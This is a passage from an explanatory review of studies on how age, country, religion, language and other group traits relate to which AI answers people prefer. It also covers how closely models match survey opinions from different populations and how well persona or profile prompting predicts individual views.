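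Participants also chose their own topics, which could create an age gap even if age makes no difference to taste. Suppose that everyone prefers model A in 60% of conversations about health and 45% of conversations about sport. If young people spend 20% of their conversations on health and the rest on sport, they prefer A 48% of the time. If older people spend 60% on health and the rest on sport, they prefer A 54% of the time. The two groups prefer different models overall, although their preferences on each topic are the same. This could realistically affect PRISM, where Kirk and colleagues found that older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people did.

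HUMAINE used its topic labels only to describe the conversations, not to adjust the rankings. The researchers have released the data, so others could compare age groups within a single topic. If the gap between young and old was much smaller within a topic, a developer should improve the model's answers about health instead of building a version for older people.

Safety researchers had already used a design that avoids this problem. In DICES, a dataset from 2023, several people with known demographics rated the safety of each conversation, so a gap between groups can't arise because they discussed different things. D3CODE, from 2024, likewise contains judgments of offensive language from people in 21 countries. Both datasets cover only judgments of harm, however, and people who agree about harm may still prefer different answers to a harmless question.

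HUMAINE also compared only a few groupings. It left out religion, gender and education, so "age matters most" means that age mattered more than politics and ethnicity. If older participants had less schooling, for example, education could explain some of the age effect. The study covered two mostly English-speaking countries, so we can learn little from it about nation or language. Nation may still matter, because Americans and Britons aged 55 and over ranked the model Magistral five places apart, compared with four places between the youngest and oldest Americans. The researchers chose Magistral because its rank varied widely, so this one example isn't enough to establish that nation matters, but it is a reason to report the two countries separately.

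### Combinations of groups

Petrova and colleagues checked their additive assumption against how often people in each combination of groups declared a tie. For a pair of groupings such as politics and ethnicity, they predicted each combination's tie rate by adding one adjustment for the political group and one for the ethnic group to the overall average. The interaction is the difference between the actual tie rate and this prediction.

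| Pair of groupings | US: share of variation due to interaction | US: largest interaction | UK: share of variation due to interaction | UK: largest interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and politics | 7% | 0.9 points | 35% | 3.6 points |
| Age and ethnicity | 41% | 2.0 points | 29% | 2.3 points |
| Politics and ethnicity | 41% | 1.9 points | 50% | 8.5 points |

The percentages are large shares of a small quantity, the variation among group averages. The researchers read them as signs that political affiliation and ethnicity combine into distinctive patterns, but in the United States no combination differed from its prediction by more than two percentage points. The smallest American combinations had about 170 comparisons. With a tie rate near 11%, a figure based on that many comparisons has a standard error of 2.4 points, so most of the American interaction could be noise.

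The British figure of 8.5 points is harder to judge because some combinations had very few comparisons. Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, made only 26, which gives a standard error of about six points. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that such small numbers may have inflated the British estimates.

Tie rates are also an indirect test, because two groups can declare ties equally often but prefer opposite AI models. The additive model might miss real differences between, for example, Black and white Conservatives, and the check on tie rates would not reveal them. To detect such differences, researchers would have to recruit more people from the rare combinations and compare which AI models they chose.

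### What people ask for in their own words

People can also describe how they want an AI to behave, instead of choosing between answers. PRISM's participants did this in a few sentences each before their conversations. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, followed by a mixture of helpfulness, friendliness and care, at 23%.

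The groupings that most consistently predicted these requests were gender, education and cultural region. Age mattered only now and then, and the analysis did not include religion or politics. Some of the larger gaps, after allowing for the other characteristics, were these:

| Group | Request | Difference from the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Helpfulness, friendliness and care | 12.5 points less often |
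| People with a graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | 10.7 points more often |
| Latin Americans | Truthfulness | 13.3 points less often |
| People from Germanic Europe | Caution and critical thinking | 21.4 points more often |
| People from Nordic countries | Adapting to the user or the situation | 19.2 points more often |

Even with these gaps, most of the disagreement is within groups. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a 12.5-point gap between them on a request that 23% of people make accounts for about 2% of the variance in who makes it.

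The analysis could understate or overstate the differences between groups. Two people who sorted the same replies agreed only moderately, and sorting errors usually make groups look more alike than they are. But the researchers used the same replies to choose which characteristics to test and to run the tests, for 13 different values, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They call the results exploratory. A reply of about 40 words also shows what came to mind first, and a person who doesn't mention politeness may take it for granted.

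HUMAINE and this analysis together suggest that age may well predict which model someone prefers without predicting what they ask for. An older and a younger person can both ask for a truthful, friendly assistant and then disagree about which of two answers is friendlier. People can also use the same word for wishes that may conflict. Among those who explained what they meant by truthfulness, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted to be told things even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. A developer who counted requests for truthfulness in each group would record these people as agreeing.

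Some disagreements are visible without grouping people. Of those who commented on whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings.

In a much smaller IBM study, *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), 57 people judged answers that a second model had rewritten to remove harmful content. Native language, experience of working with AI and familiarity with annotation all had statistically significant effects on their judgments. The annotation result depends on only six participants who had annotated before. The language groups were more balanced, with 33 native English speakers and 24 others. However, participants also marked answers down for minor grammatical errors, and people notice different errors in a second language, so a gap between native and non-native speakers may reflect differences in reading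 more than differences in values.

### How people define their own culture

Researchers usually decide which attribute stands for a person's culture, but van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked people directly in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*. They surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries and had each pick, from a list of 19 identities, the three that mattered most when thinking about culture.

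| Identity | Chosen among the top three |
|---|---|
| Religion or tradition | 48% |
| Family | 39% |
| Nationality | 36% |
| Ethnicity or tribe | 34% |
| Education | 29% |
| Area where I live | 25% |
| Political affiliation | 5% |

Nearly two thirds of people left nationality out of their top three identities. It still matters to people, because they chose it more often than the 16% expected if they had picked at random. "Religion or tradition" was a single option, so it may have ranked first partly because some people chose it for traditions such as festivals and food rather than for religion.

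The averages combine countries whose answers were very different. Ethnicity or tribe came first in Indonesia (74%) and Nigeria (70%), education in Italy (60%), and the local area in Japan (53%). A company that used the overall figures to choose one way of grouping people worldwide would go against what people in these countries said. The samples also have gaps. For instance, all the Nigerian respondents were under 35, so the survey can't show what older Nigerians would have chosen.

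The list did not include age or language, so their absence from the results is not evidence that they don't matter. When people defined culture in their own words, they often mentioned language, and some Nigerians named Igbo and Yoruba among the things that mattered most to their culture.

An identity can matter a great deal to people without predicting which answers they prefer. For example, two devout people of different faiths may want the same help with a CV. The survey is better evidence of where mistakes would hurt people than of which answers they prefer. In every country, more than a fifth of respondents said there were aspects of their culture that AI should never represent, and religious symbols, texts and practices were a recurring example. Of those who chose religion or tradition as important, 66% also considered it sensitive for AI to depict, compared with 53% of those who chose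 nationality.

Some identities that few people chose were sensitive to most of those who chose them. Only 4% chose caste, but 65% of them considered it sensitive. Only 5% chose political affiliation, but 63% of them considered it sensitive. A developer who dropped both because few people chose them would overlook users who are about as likely to object to a careless answer as those who chose religion.

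## Whose survey answers AI models match: country against social group

Researchers can also test a finished model by giving it a questionnaire that thousands of people have already answered and checking whose answers are closest to the model's. Most of these tests compare a model either with countries or with social groups inside one country. A European study from August 2026 made both comparisons. It found that a person's country predicts how closely their answers match a model's at least as well as fifteen facts about their social position do, and that the two together predict it much better than either alone.

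### Two tests that fixed their groups in advance

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer. This produces a distribution, like the shares of people in a poll, which they compared with the distributions of 60 American groups:

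score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

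The table compares an early model with a later one that OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

| American group | ada (no human feedback) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |

The later model matched every group less closely than the early one, partly because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and no real group is that unanimous. The closest groups also changed, from moderates and people on low incomes to liberals and people on high incomes. In the later model, the gap between the best and worst matched ideological groups (0.060) was nearly four times the gap between income groups (0.016).

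Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey (WVS). They gave it to one model from the AI company Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

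For each question, GlobalOpinionQA records the share of a country's people who chose each answer. When Pew asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that answer a probability of about 1%. The dataset records the 41% but not whether those Americans were poor, old or Republican. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that national figures hide variation within countries, and call using them a simplifying assumption.

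OpinionQA could therefore reveal only gaps between social groups, such as liberals and conservatives, and GlobalOpinionQA could reveal only gaps between countries, such as the US and Russia, so neither could show which kind of gap was bigger.

Later studies have mostly grouped people by country. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared the answers of newer models, including GPT-5, with those of people in 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched Americans (0.897) much better than Egyptians (0.786) and did not match Chinese people especially well, so a developer can't assume that a model built in a country will share its people's views. The researchers also compared the models with earlier rounds of the survey and found them closest to present-day opinion, but they didn't group people by religion, age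 or other social characteristics.

### One score for each person

Wightman, Bied and De Bie avoided choosing between the two designs in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* by scoring each model against every respondent separately. They used the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey (ESS), with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. (One of Mistral's models counts twice, at two reasoning settings.)

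The researchers put each question to each model 20 times, in English, and took the most common answer. At least one model refused eight of the 53 items every time, which left 45 for the main analysis. For one person, one model and one question,

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R

where R is the length of the scale. If a person answers 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model answers 7, the score is 0.6. (The paper describes R as the number of answer options in one place and as the range of the scale in another. This example uses the range.) Averaging over the questions gives each person one score for each model. Since the score belongs to a person, the researchers could then group people by country, religion, income or anything else the survey had recorded.

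The next table shows some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models.

| Groups | Gap in average score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria (best and worst matched countries) | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

A gap of 0.090 means that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the models' answers were typically about 0.9 points further from a Bulgarian's than from a Swede's. The widest gap within any social variable, between Protestants and Muslims, is about half a point.

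Comparing the widest gaps favours country over denomination, because there are 30 countries and far fewer denominations. If group averages follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 30 groups will be about 4.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 2.8 for eight groups. So the widest gap between countries would probably be larger even if countries and denominations varied equally.

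Among social groups, the models' answers were closer to those of people who were richer, better educated and less religious. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and gay rights may explain the religious gap, since most models either refused to answer these or answered in favour of equal rights. Age had no consistent effect. On average the models matched the youngest and oldest people worst, but this came from combining models with opposite patterns, so a developer who wants to know whether a particular model matches older people poorly has to test that model.

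### Country and social position explain different parts of the match

To compare the groupings more fairly, the researchers trained programs to predict each person's score from their country, from 15 social variables, or from both. The social variables covered religion, generation, gender, ethnicity, migration, education, work, money, where people live, political interest and internet use. The test was how well a program predicted the scores of people it hadn't seen:

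R² = 1 − (squared errors of the program / squared errors of guessing the average)

Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variance in scores, depending on the model, and 15% to 22% for most models. For every model, country explained about as much of the variance as all 15 social variables together, or more.

Country and social variables together explained the most, at 28% to 43% of the variation. For Claude Opus 4.7, country alone explained at most 22% and the combination explained 43%, so the social variables added at least 21 percentage points. They would have added almost nothing if social position mattered only because rich and poor people live in different countries.

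Even the best combination leaves most of the variance unexplained. Guessing a person's score from their country and all 15 social facts gives a typical error only 15% to 24% smaller than always guessing the average. Two Polish women with the same age, faith, job and income can still differ widely in how closely their answers match a model's.

The researchers also compared additive programs, like HUMAINE's model, with programs that can learn combinations, such as an extra effect of being both religious and highly educated. The second kind did only slightly better for most AI models. Social characteristics therefore seem to affect the match in much the same way across Europe, so a developer could estimate the effect of education without recruiting graduates of every faith in every country.

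### A close match doesn't mean similar values

These percentages describe how people differ in their distance from a model, not how they differ from one another. In the invented cases below, people in two countries answer one question on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answers in country 1 | Answers in country 2 | Model's answer | Score in country 1 | Score in country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 2 | Everyone says 8 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
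| Everyone says 2 | Everyone says 8 | 8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Everyone says 5 | Half say 0, half say 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, country explains all the variance in people's answers but none of the variance in their scores, because the model's answer is equally far from both countries' answers. The second row has the same people but a different model answer, and country now explains all the variance in scores. In the third row, the national averages are identical, yet country again explains all the variance in scores. Any single answer is far from many people in an evenly divided country, so a low national score can mean that people there disagree with one another.

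The European results also depend on the model. Every model's answers were compared with the same answers from 50,116 people, but country explained 28% of the variance in scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 7% for Mistral Large. That difference must come from the models' answers. Mistral Large tended to choose the middle of the scale, as in the first row, which may be why country explained so little of the variance in its scores.

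Answers near the midpoint also raise the score, since the midpoint is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer. Mistral Large had the second-highest average score of the ten models (0.71). A developer could raise a model's score by making its answers more noncommittal, without serving anyone better.

The share of variance in scores helps developers find users whose views are far from a particular model's. It can't replace the intraclass correlation (ICC) or the cultural fixation index (CFST) as a measure of how much groups disagree, and developers would have to measure it again for each new model.

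### Country gaps remain when populations are made alike

Perhaps models match Swedes' answers better than Bulgarians' only because Sweden has more of the kinds of people whose answers models match well, such as the highly educated. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up.

They first trained a program to guess a person's country from the 15 social variables. It picked the right one of the 30 countries 35% of the time. Each person's weight was then

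weight = survey weight / estimated chance that someone with these characteristics lives in this country

This gives more weight to people who are unusual for their country but common in the survey as a whole.

Suppose two countries have the same population, and 20% of people in the first and 60% in the second are graduates. In both countries, graduates score 0.70 and everyone else 0.60, so the national averages are 0.62 and 0.66. A quarter of all graduates live in the first country, so each graduate there gets a weight of 1 / 0.25 = 4. Two thirds of non-graduates live there, so each gets a weight of 1.5. After weighting, graduates make up 0.2 × 4 / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 40% of the first country. The same calculation gives 40% in the second, so both national averages become 0.64.

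In the real data, the gaps between countries hardly changed. The standard deviation of the countries' average scores fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest proportional fall was 15%, for Mistral Large. Differences in social make-up therefore explain little of why some countries match the models better.

The test is weakest for religion, the variable with the widest gap. Reweighting works only if every country contains enough people of each kind, and some countries have very few Muslims or Orthodox Christians. The researchers report that noticeable differences in religious denomination remained after reweighting. They also had to cap the weights of 2,317 people who were extremely unusual for their country, and Israel's position depended on whether they capped these people's weights or excluded the people entirely. Some of the apparent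 effect of country could still be an effect of religion.

### The questions decide how much country matters

The researchers repeated the comparison with only the survey's 21 questions on Shalom Schwartz's basic values. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less of the variance than before, both in absolute terms and relative to the social variables. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception, as country still explained much more of its variance than the social variables did.

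The other questions cover subjects like European unification, trust in the United Nations, climate change and adoption by gay couples. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to these may reflect a country's political climate and media. People in one country hear the same arguments about European unification for years, whatever their income, but few countries hold a national debate about whether it's good to seek adventure. The result also fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in different countries largely agree on basic values.

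A developer should therefore choose the survey questions before choosing how to group people. If a chatbot will often discuss migration or the European Union, the developer should look first at gaps between countries. Testing that chatbot only on basic values would be risky, because people who agree that equality matters can disagree about a law meant to promote it. If a chatbot mostly helps people decide what they want from a career, the basic-value results suggest starting with social groups.

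The basic-value scores are harder to interpret, however. The prompt describes people, such as someone who wants to be rich, and asks how much each "is or is not like you". It's unclear what a true answer would be for a model, which has no money. The scores also use people's raw ratings, without centring them to correct for a habit of choosing high numbers. The researchers did check for a tendency to give extreme answers, and concluded that it could explain only part of the pattern in their main results.

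### What the European study left out

The study can't show whether political ideology matters more than country, because the researchers never grouped people by ideology. The survey asks people to place themselves between left and right, but the researchers used this only as a question for the models. At least one model refused to answer all 20 times it was asked, so the main analysis excludes the question. The researchers didn't group people by language either.

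Other researchers could use the survey data to add left–right position as a sixteenth variable. The OpinionQA results suggest that it would help predict whose answers match a model's. But part of its success would be circular, as in the American data, because the survey also asks about political subjects such as income inequality.

Using only English prompts may have distorted the gaps between countries, since most Bulgarians, for example, would write to a chatbot in Bulgarian. In the study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, translating the prompt into Chinese raised DeepSeek-R1's match with people in China from 0.817 to 0.850. This increase is more than a quarter of the gap between the model's scores for the United States and Egypt. Translating the prompt into German barely changed GPT-5's match with Germans, which was 0.883 in English and 0.880 in German. *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, which put comparable,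 professionally produced versions of European survey questions to more than thirty models in eight languages, also found that some answers depended on the language.

Small changes in format can matter as much. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. For five leading models of the time, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same questions. The European study repeated its prompts but never reworded them. When its researchers accounted for variation between repeats, the models' overall scores moved noticeably but the gaps between groups stayed stable. This suggests that the gaps are not due to chance variation between repeats, but a different format could still move a model's answers towards one group and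 away from another.

### Comparing people without a model

Europe also covers a narrow range of countries, so its results might not hold worldwide. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) includes a wider comparison of human answers alone, using WVS data from 59 countries. The paper compares pairs of groups that differ in only one characteristic, such as young women in two countries, or young women and young men in the same country. It measures the difference between the two groups' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

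| Characteristic that differs | Average difference in answers |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.478 |
| Education | 0.288 |
| Income | 0.281 |
| Age | 0.272 |
| Gender | 0.214 |

Country made by far the most difference. Its true lead may be larger, because small samples differ by chance even when they come from the same population, and this raises all five figures. But Jian and colleagues did not test religion or ideology, the two groupings most likely to make a comparable difference.

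Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) did include religion in *DVMap*, where they trained a program to predict WVS answers from people's characteristics. For some questions, the program relied more on religion, income or occupation than on country. Their ranking method tends to favour characteristics with many categories, such as occupation, so the exact order is uncertain. The two results are compatible, since country can matter most on average even if religion matters more for a particular question. A developer who groups people by country should still check religion separately on questions where a wrong answer would offend believers.

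## Telling a model a person's country, language or other group

If a model's answers suit Swedes better than Bulgarians, the simplest remedy is to tell it that the user is Bulgarian. In experiments, naming a country usually moves a model's answers a little closer to that country's survey results, while changing only the language of the question usually doesn't. Neither method helps much in guessing what a particular person thinks.

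### Separating language from country

Someone who writes to a chatbot in Hindi is probably in India, so it's hard to tell whether a model is reacting to the language or to the country. The researchers behind *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* separated the two by pairing some languages with several countries. They used Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, English for Britain, Kenya and the United States, and Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. (French, Hindi, Russian and Chinese had only one country each, so they can't separate the two.)

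GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B answered 101 World Values Survey (WVS) questions in four versions. One version was simply the question in the local language. In the others, the user mentioned being from the country, or asked the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The researchers scored each version by how much closer it came to real people's answers than the model's plain English answer did:

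gain = distance of the plain English answer − distance of the new answer

Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative gain means that the answer moved away from real people's.

| Model | Language only | User mentions country | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
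| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average, but only Gemini's answers moved closer to those of the language's speakers. The comparison with the other columns isn't exact, because the researchers compared the language-only answers with those of everyone interviewed in that language, and the other answers with those of people in one country.

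GPT-5.4's predictions closed about a fifth of the original distance of 0.343. No model could have closed all of it, because each gave a single answer and real people's answers varied. For example, if people split evenly among four ordered options, even the best single answer is 0.33 away from them.

Results for English-speaking countries show most clearly that knowing a person's language can't replace knowing their country. Kenya was among the countries where naming the country improved predictions most, but GPT-5.4's predictions improved by only 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Britain. Qwen's predictions for both countries were worse than its answers in English with no country named. Naming a country seems to help when its people's views are far from the model's usual answers, but when they are already close, the model tends to adjust too much or in the wrong direction.

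Results also varied by topic. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science, where differences between countries are large and well known. It did badly on trust in institutions, where it greatly overestimated how much people in India trust them and failed to predict the unusually high trust in China.

Predictions gained the most for three of the four models, but chatbot users rarely ask for one. They are more likely to mention where they live and then ask something else, and that version had the smallest gains of the three that name a country. It also isn't obvious that mentioning a country should change the answer. A Jordanian who asks a chatbot for its view of a moral question may not want the average Jordanian's view. So prediction is a good way to test what a model knows about a country, but a high score doesn't show how the model should treat people from there.

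Gemini's narrow lead is less impressive because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Using a locally built model didn't help. When the Arabic model Jais made predictions, its answers moved away from those of Arab respondents (−0.022), while the answers of all four larger models moved closer.

### Fluency doesn't bring local values

Perhaps changing the language fails because models are less fluent outside English. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying several random people on a topic. The prompts never named a country. Another model marked each imagined reply as for or against, and the researchers calculated the share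 in favour for every topic. They then used a rank correlation to compare the topics' order of popularity with the order in real surveys (1 means the same order, 0 no relation).

Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched speakers' values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models did worse. These trends are rough because each family had only three models, but the decline in Dutch suggests that fluency alone isn't enough for a model to match speakers' values.

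The best match was only about 0.4. Most pairs of countries in the study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, on a slightly different measure. A program that always returned American survey results, whatever the prompt, would therefore probably have matched Danes better than any of these models did.

The researchers also checked whether each model was closer to Americans than to people in the countries where the language is native.

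| Language of the prompt | Models closer to American values |
|---|---|
| English | 6 of 6 |
| Dutch | 5 of 6 |
| Danish | 3 of 6 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 |

Half the models leaned towards the United States even in Danish, which should be an easy case because nearly all its speakers live in one country. The Portuguese result shows that this lean isn't inevitable. Some of the poor matching was also noise, since the models' answers on the same topic varied more between prompts than survey results vary between random samples of people. A model's consistency predicted its match better than its language skill did. Current models may be more consistent, but the language-only results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that fluency still isn't enough for a good match.

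### How a model can match a country and represent nobody

Suppose people in some country rate how acceptable divorce is from 0 to 10. Of every 100, 40 answer 1, 10 answer 6 and 50 answer 8. Their average is 5, which nobody chose. Here are three ways a model could answer on their behalf.

| What the model does | Its average answer | Chance that it gives a random person's own answer | Average distance from a random person |
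|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | 5 | 0% | 3.2 |
| Always answers 8 | 8 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Answers 1, 6 and 8 as often as people do | 5 | 42% | 3.4 |

The first model matches the national average but doesn't represent any individual's view. Only the third model reproduces the country's disagreement, but it scores worst on distance from individuals because it often gives a liberal answer for a conservative person and vice versa. If a developer trains a model to come as close as possible to individuals without telling it who holds which view, the training rewards the model for leaving out the minority's views.

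Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found something like this in real models. They further trained six small open models on WVS answers from 14 countries. Each prompt described a person by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The researchers tested the models on 31 questions for 80 people from each country.

The extra training brought the models' answers 2 to 12 points out of 100 closer to those people's answers. It also made the models' answers far more uniform.

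| | Real people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers for people in different countries (0 to 100) | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Number of different options chosen per question | 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Share of answers that match the most common human answer | 50% | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% |

The first row is about differences between countries, not within them. But a model that uses barely more than one option per question must be giving nearly everyone the same answer, including people in the same country. The models already used too few options before the extra training, when their only information about each person was the description in the prompt.

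These figures probably exaggerate how much information the models had lost, because the researchers always took each model's most likely answer. If a model had learned perfectly that 55% of Nigerians answer yes to a question, and the rest of the description didn't help predict the answer, its most likely answer would still have been yes for every Nigerian. Drawing answers at random according to the model's probabilities might have restored some of the variety.

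That can't be the whole explanation, though. When asked how much they trust people of other nationalities, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat". Nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. A model that had learned the real proportions would have given the majority's answer.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the Nigerians whom the models matched worst. For them, training on all 14 countries improved the match for three models and worsened it for the other three, one of them by more than a quarter. The average score can therefore rise even as the match gets worse for people whom the model already served badly.

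### Why a few facts about a person predict so little

A longer description might let a model tell the 40 people who answer 1 from the 50 who answer 8. To see how far this could work, *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) first used regression, without a language model, to measure how much of the variance in people's judgments was explained by facts about them. These were mostly facts like age, gender and education, though some datasets also recorded attitudes and habits.

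Much of the variance in ratings comes from differences between the texts rather than disagreement between people, because some texts are ruder than others and most people notice. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, excludes that variance.

| What people judged | Share of all variance that the facts explain | Share of disagreement about the same item |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 2.5% |
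| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 4% |
| Toxicity of tweets | 4.5% | 10% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 11% |
| Toxicity of posts on several sites | 10.6% | 14% |
| Vote for US president in 2012 | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The facts explained at most 10.6% of the total variance in any of the ten sets of ratings. The last column is the fairer measure, but even 14% reduces the typical error in guessing someone's rating by only about 7%. Voting is different partly because American politics is polarised, and partly because that survey's facts included political attitudes, which nearly reveal how someone voted.

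Telling language models these facts helped even less. On irony, where the facts explained about 9% of the variance, adding them to the prompt increased the share the models explained by about one percentage point on average. A version of Llama 2 improved much more on toxicity ratings, from explaining 17% of the variance to 40%, when the prompt included the rater's details. But those details explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample, so most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as the longer prompt helping the model to use the rating scale.

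Hu and Collier then gave models 21 questions from an American election survey. Personal facts predicted the answers to some questions much better than others. The best model captured about 81% of what the regression could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variation in answers, the models' predictions were often no better than chance. So these models could use personal facts when the facts were informative. The main obstacle was that the facts usually weren't informative. A stronger model can't change that, although it might find combinations that a simple regression misses.

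Training on the labels doesn't solve the problem either. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people in the United States. They gave some versions of the model each rater's age, gender, race and education, and some an ID number for the individual.

When the researchers tested the model on new texts but the same people, the demographic facts improved its predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the facts to the ID number made no real difference. When they tested it on people it had never seen, the facts gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

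The researchers found that the facts had seemed to help at first because they let the model identify individuals. Suppose that only one person in the data is a Native American man in his sixties with a doctorate. The model can learn how that man rates texts and recognise him by his description, without learning anything about older men or people with doctorates. The gains did come mostly from people with a unique combination of traits, and there was no consistent gain for people who shared a common combination.

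Developers could easily repeat this mistake. If a test includes the same people as the training data, demographic labels can look useful when the model has only memorised individuals, so the test should use new people.

Orlikowski and colleagues also found in their 2023 study that demographics added nothing once the rater's identity was known. In the same year, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that demographics helped and ID numbers did worse than the text alone, so the result may depend on the data. None of these studies tested religion across countries, or nationality on the moral questions where countries differ most. These studies are strong evidence against guessing an American's taste from age, gender, race and education, but weaker evidence about other labels.

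### Describing a person's values in words

A person's earlier choices predict their next one better than their demographic group does, but a long list of choices is hard to read or check. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried turning the list into a short description. One model uses some of a person's ratings to write a "value profile", for example that the person dislikes insults aimed at religious groups but tolerates swearing. A second model predicts the person's other ratings from the profile alone.

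The researchers measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions, using the probability that the second model gave to the person's real answer:

usable information = average of ln(probability with the information / probability without it)

For example, suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 60% with no information about the person, 75% with all their earlier ratings, and 71% with the profile. The usable information is ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.223 in the ratings and ln(0.71/0.60) = 0.168 in the profile, so the profile keeps about 75% of the usable information in the ratings.

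In the four largest of the six datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70%. Demographic facts generally gave only a small improvement that could have been chance, except in OpinionQA, the American opinion survey. There, demographics beat the profiles because the demographics included political affiliation. So politics predicts an American's opinions on public issues well, but this doesn't carry over to judgments about toxic or hateful language. Giving the model both the profile and the demographics usually worked best.

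Profiles can also define groups. The researchers took a random sample of 100 profiles written by the first model, picked the few that best fitted the raters, and assigned each person to the closest one. Two groups kept 60% of the usable information in DICES, the dataset of safety ratings, and 51% in OpinionQA. Eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. These groups also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

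But the same method kept much less information about hate speech and moral judgments, though still at least 20%. Either people disagree about those subjects in too many ways for eight groups to capture, or the method didn't find the right groups.

Profiles had an advantage over demographics because the researchers already had several ratings from each person, which developers won't always have. A new user has none, so the chatbot would have to ask some questions first. But a user can read a profile and correct it, which is much harder with a list of numbers inside a model. Being readable also makes profiles sensitive, because a good one will often reveal a person's religion or politics even if they never mentioned either.

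### Stated politics moves models the most

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared how several labels affected the same models. The questions covered contentious topics such as abortion, immigration and climate policy in the United States, Britain and Australia. Before each question, an invented user gave their race, gender, age, education and political ideology. The researchers tried 2,700 combinations and placed the models' answers on a five-point political scale.

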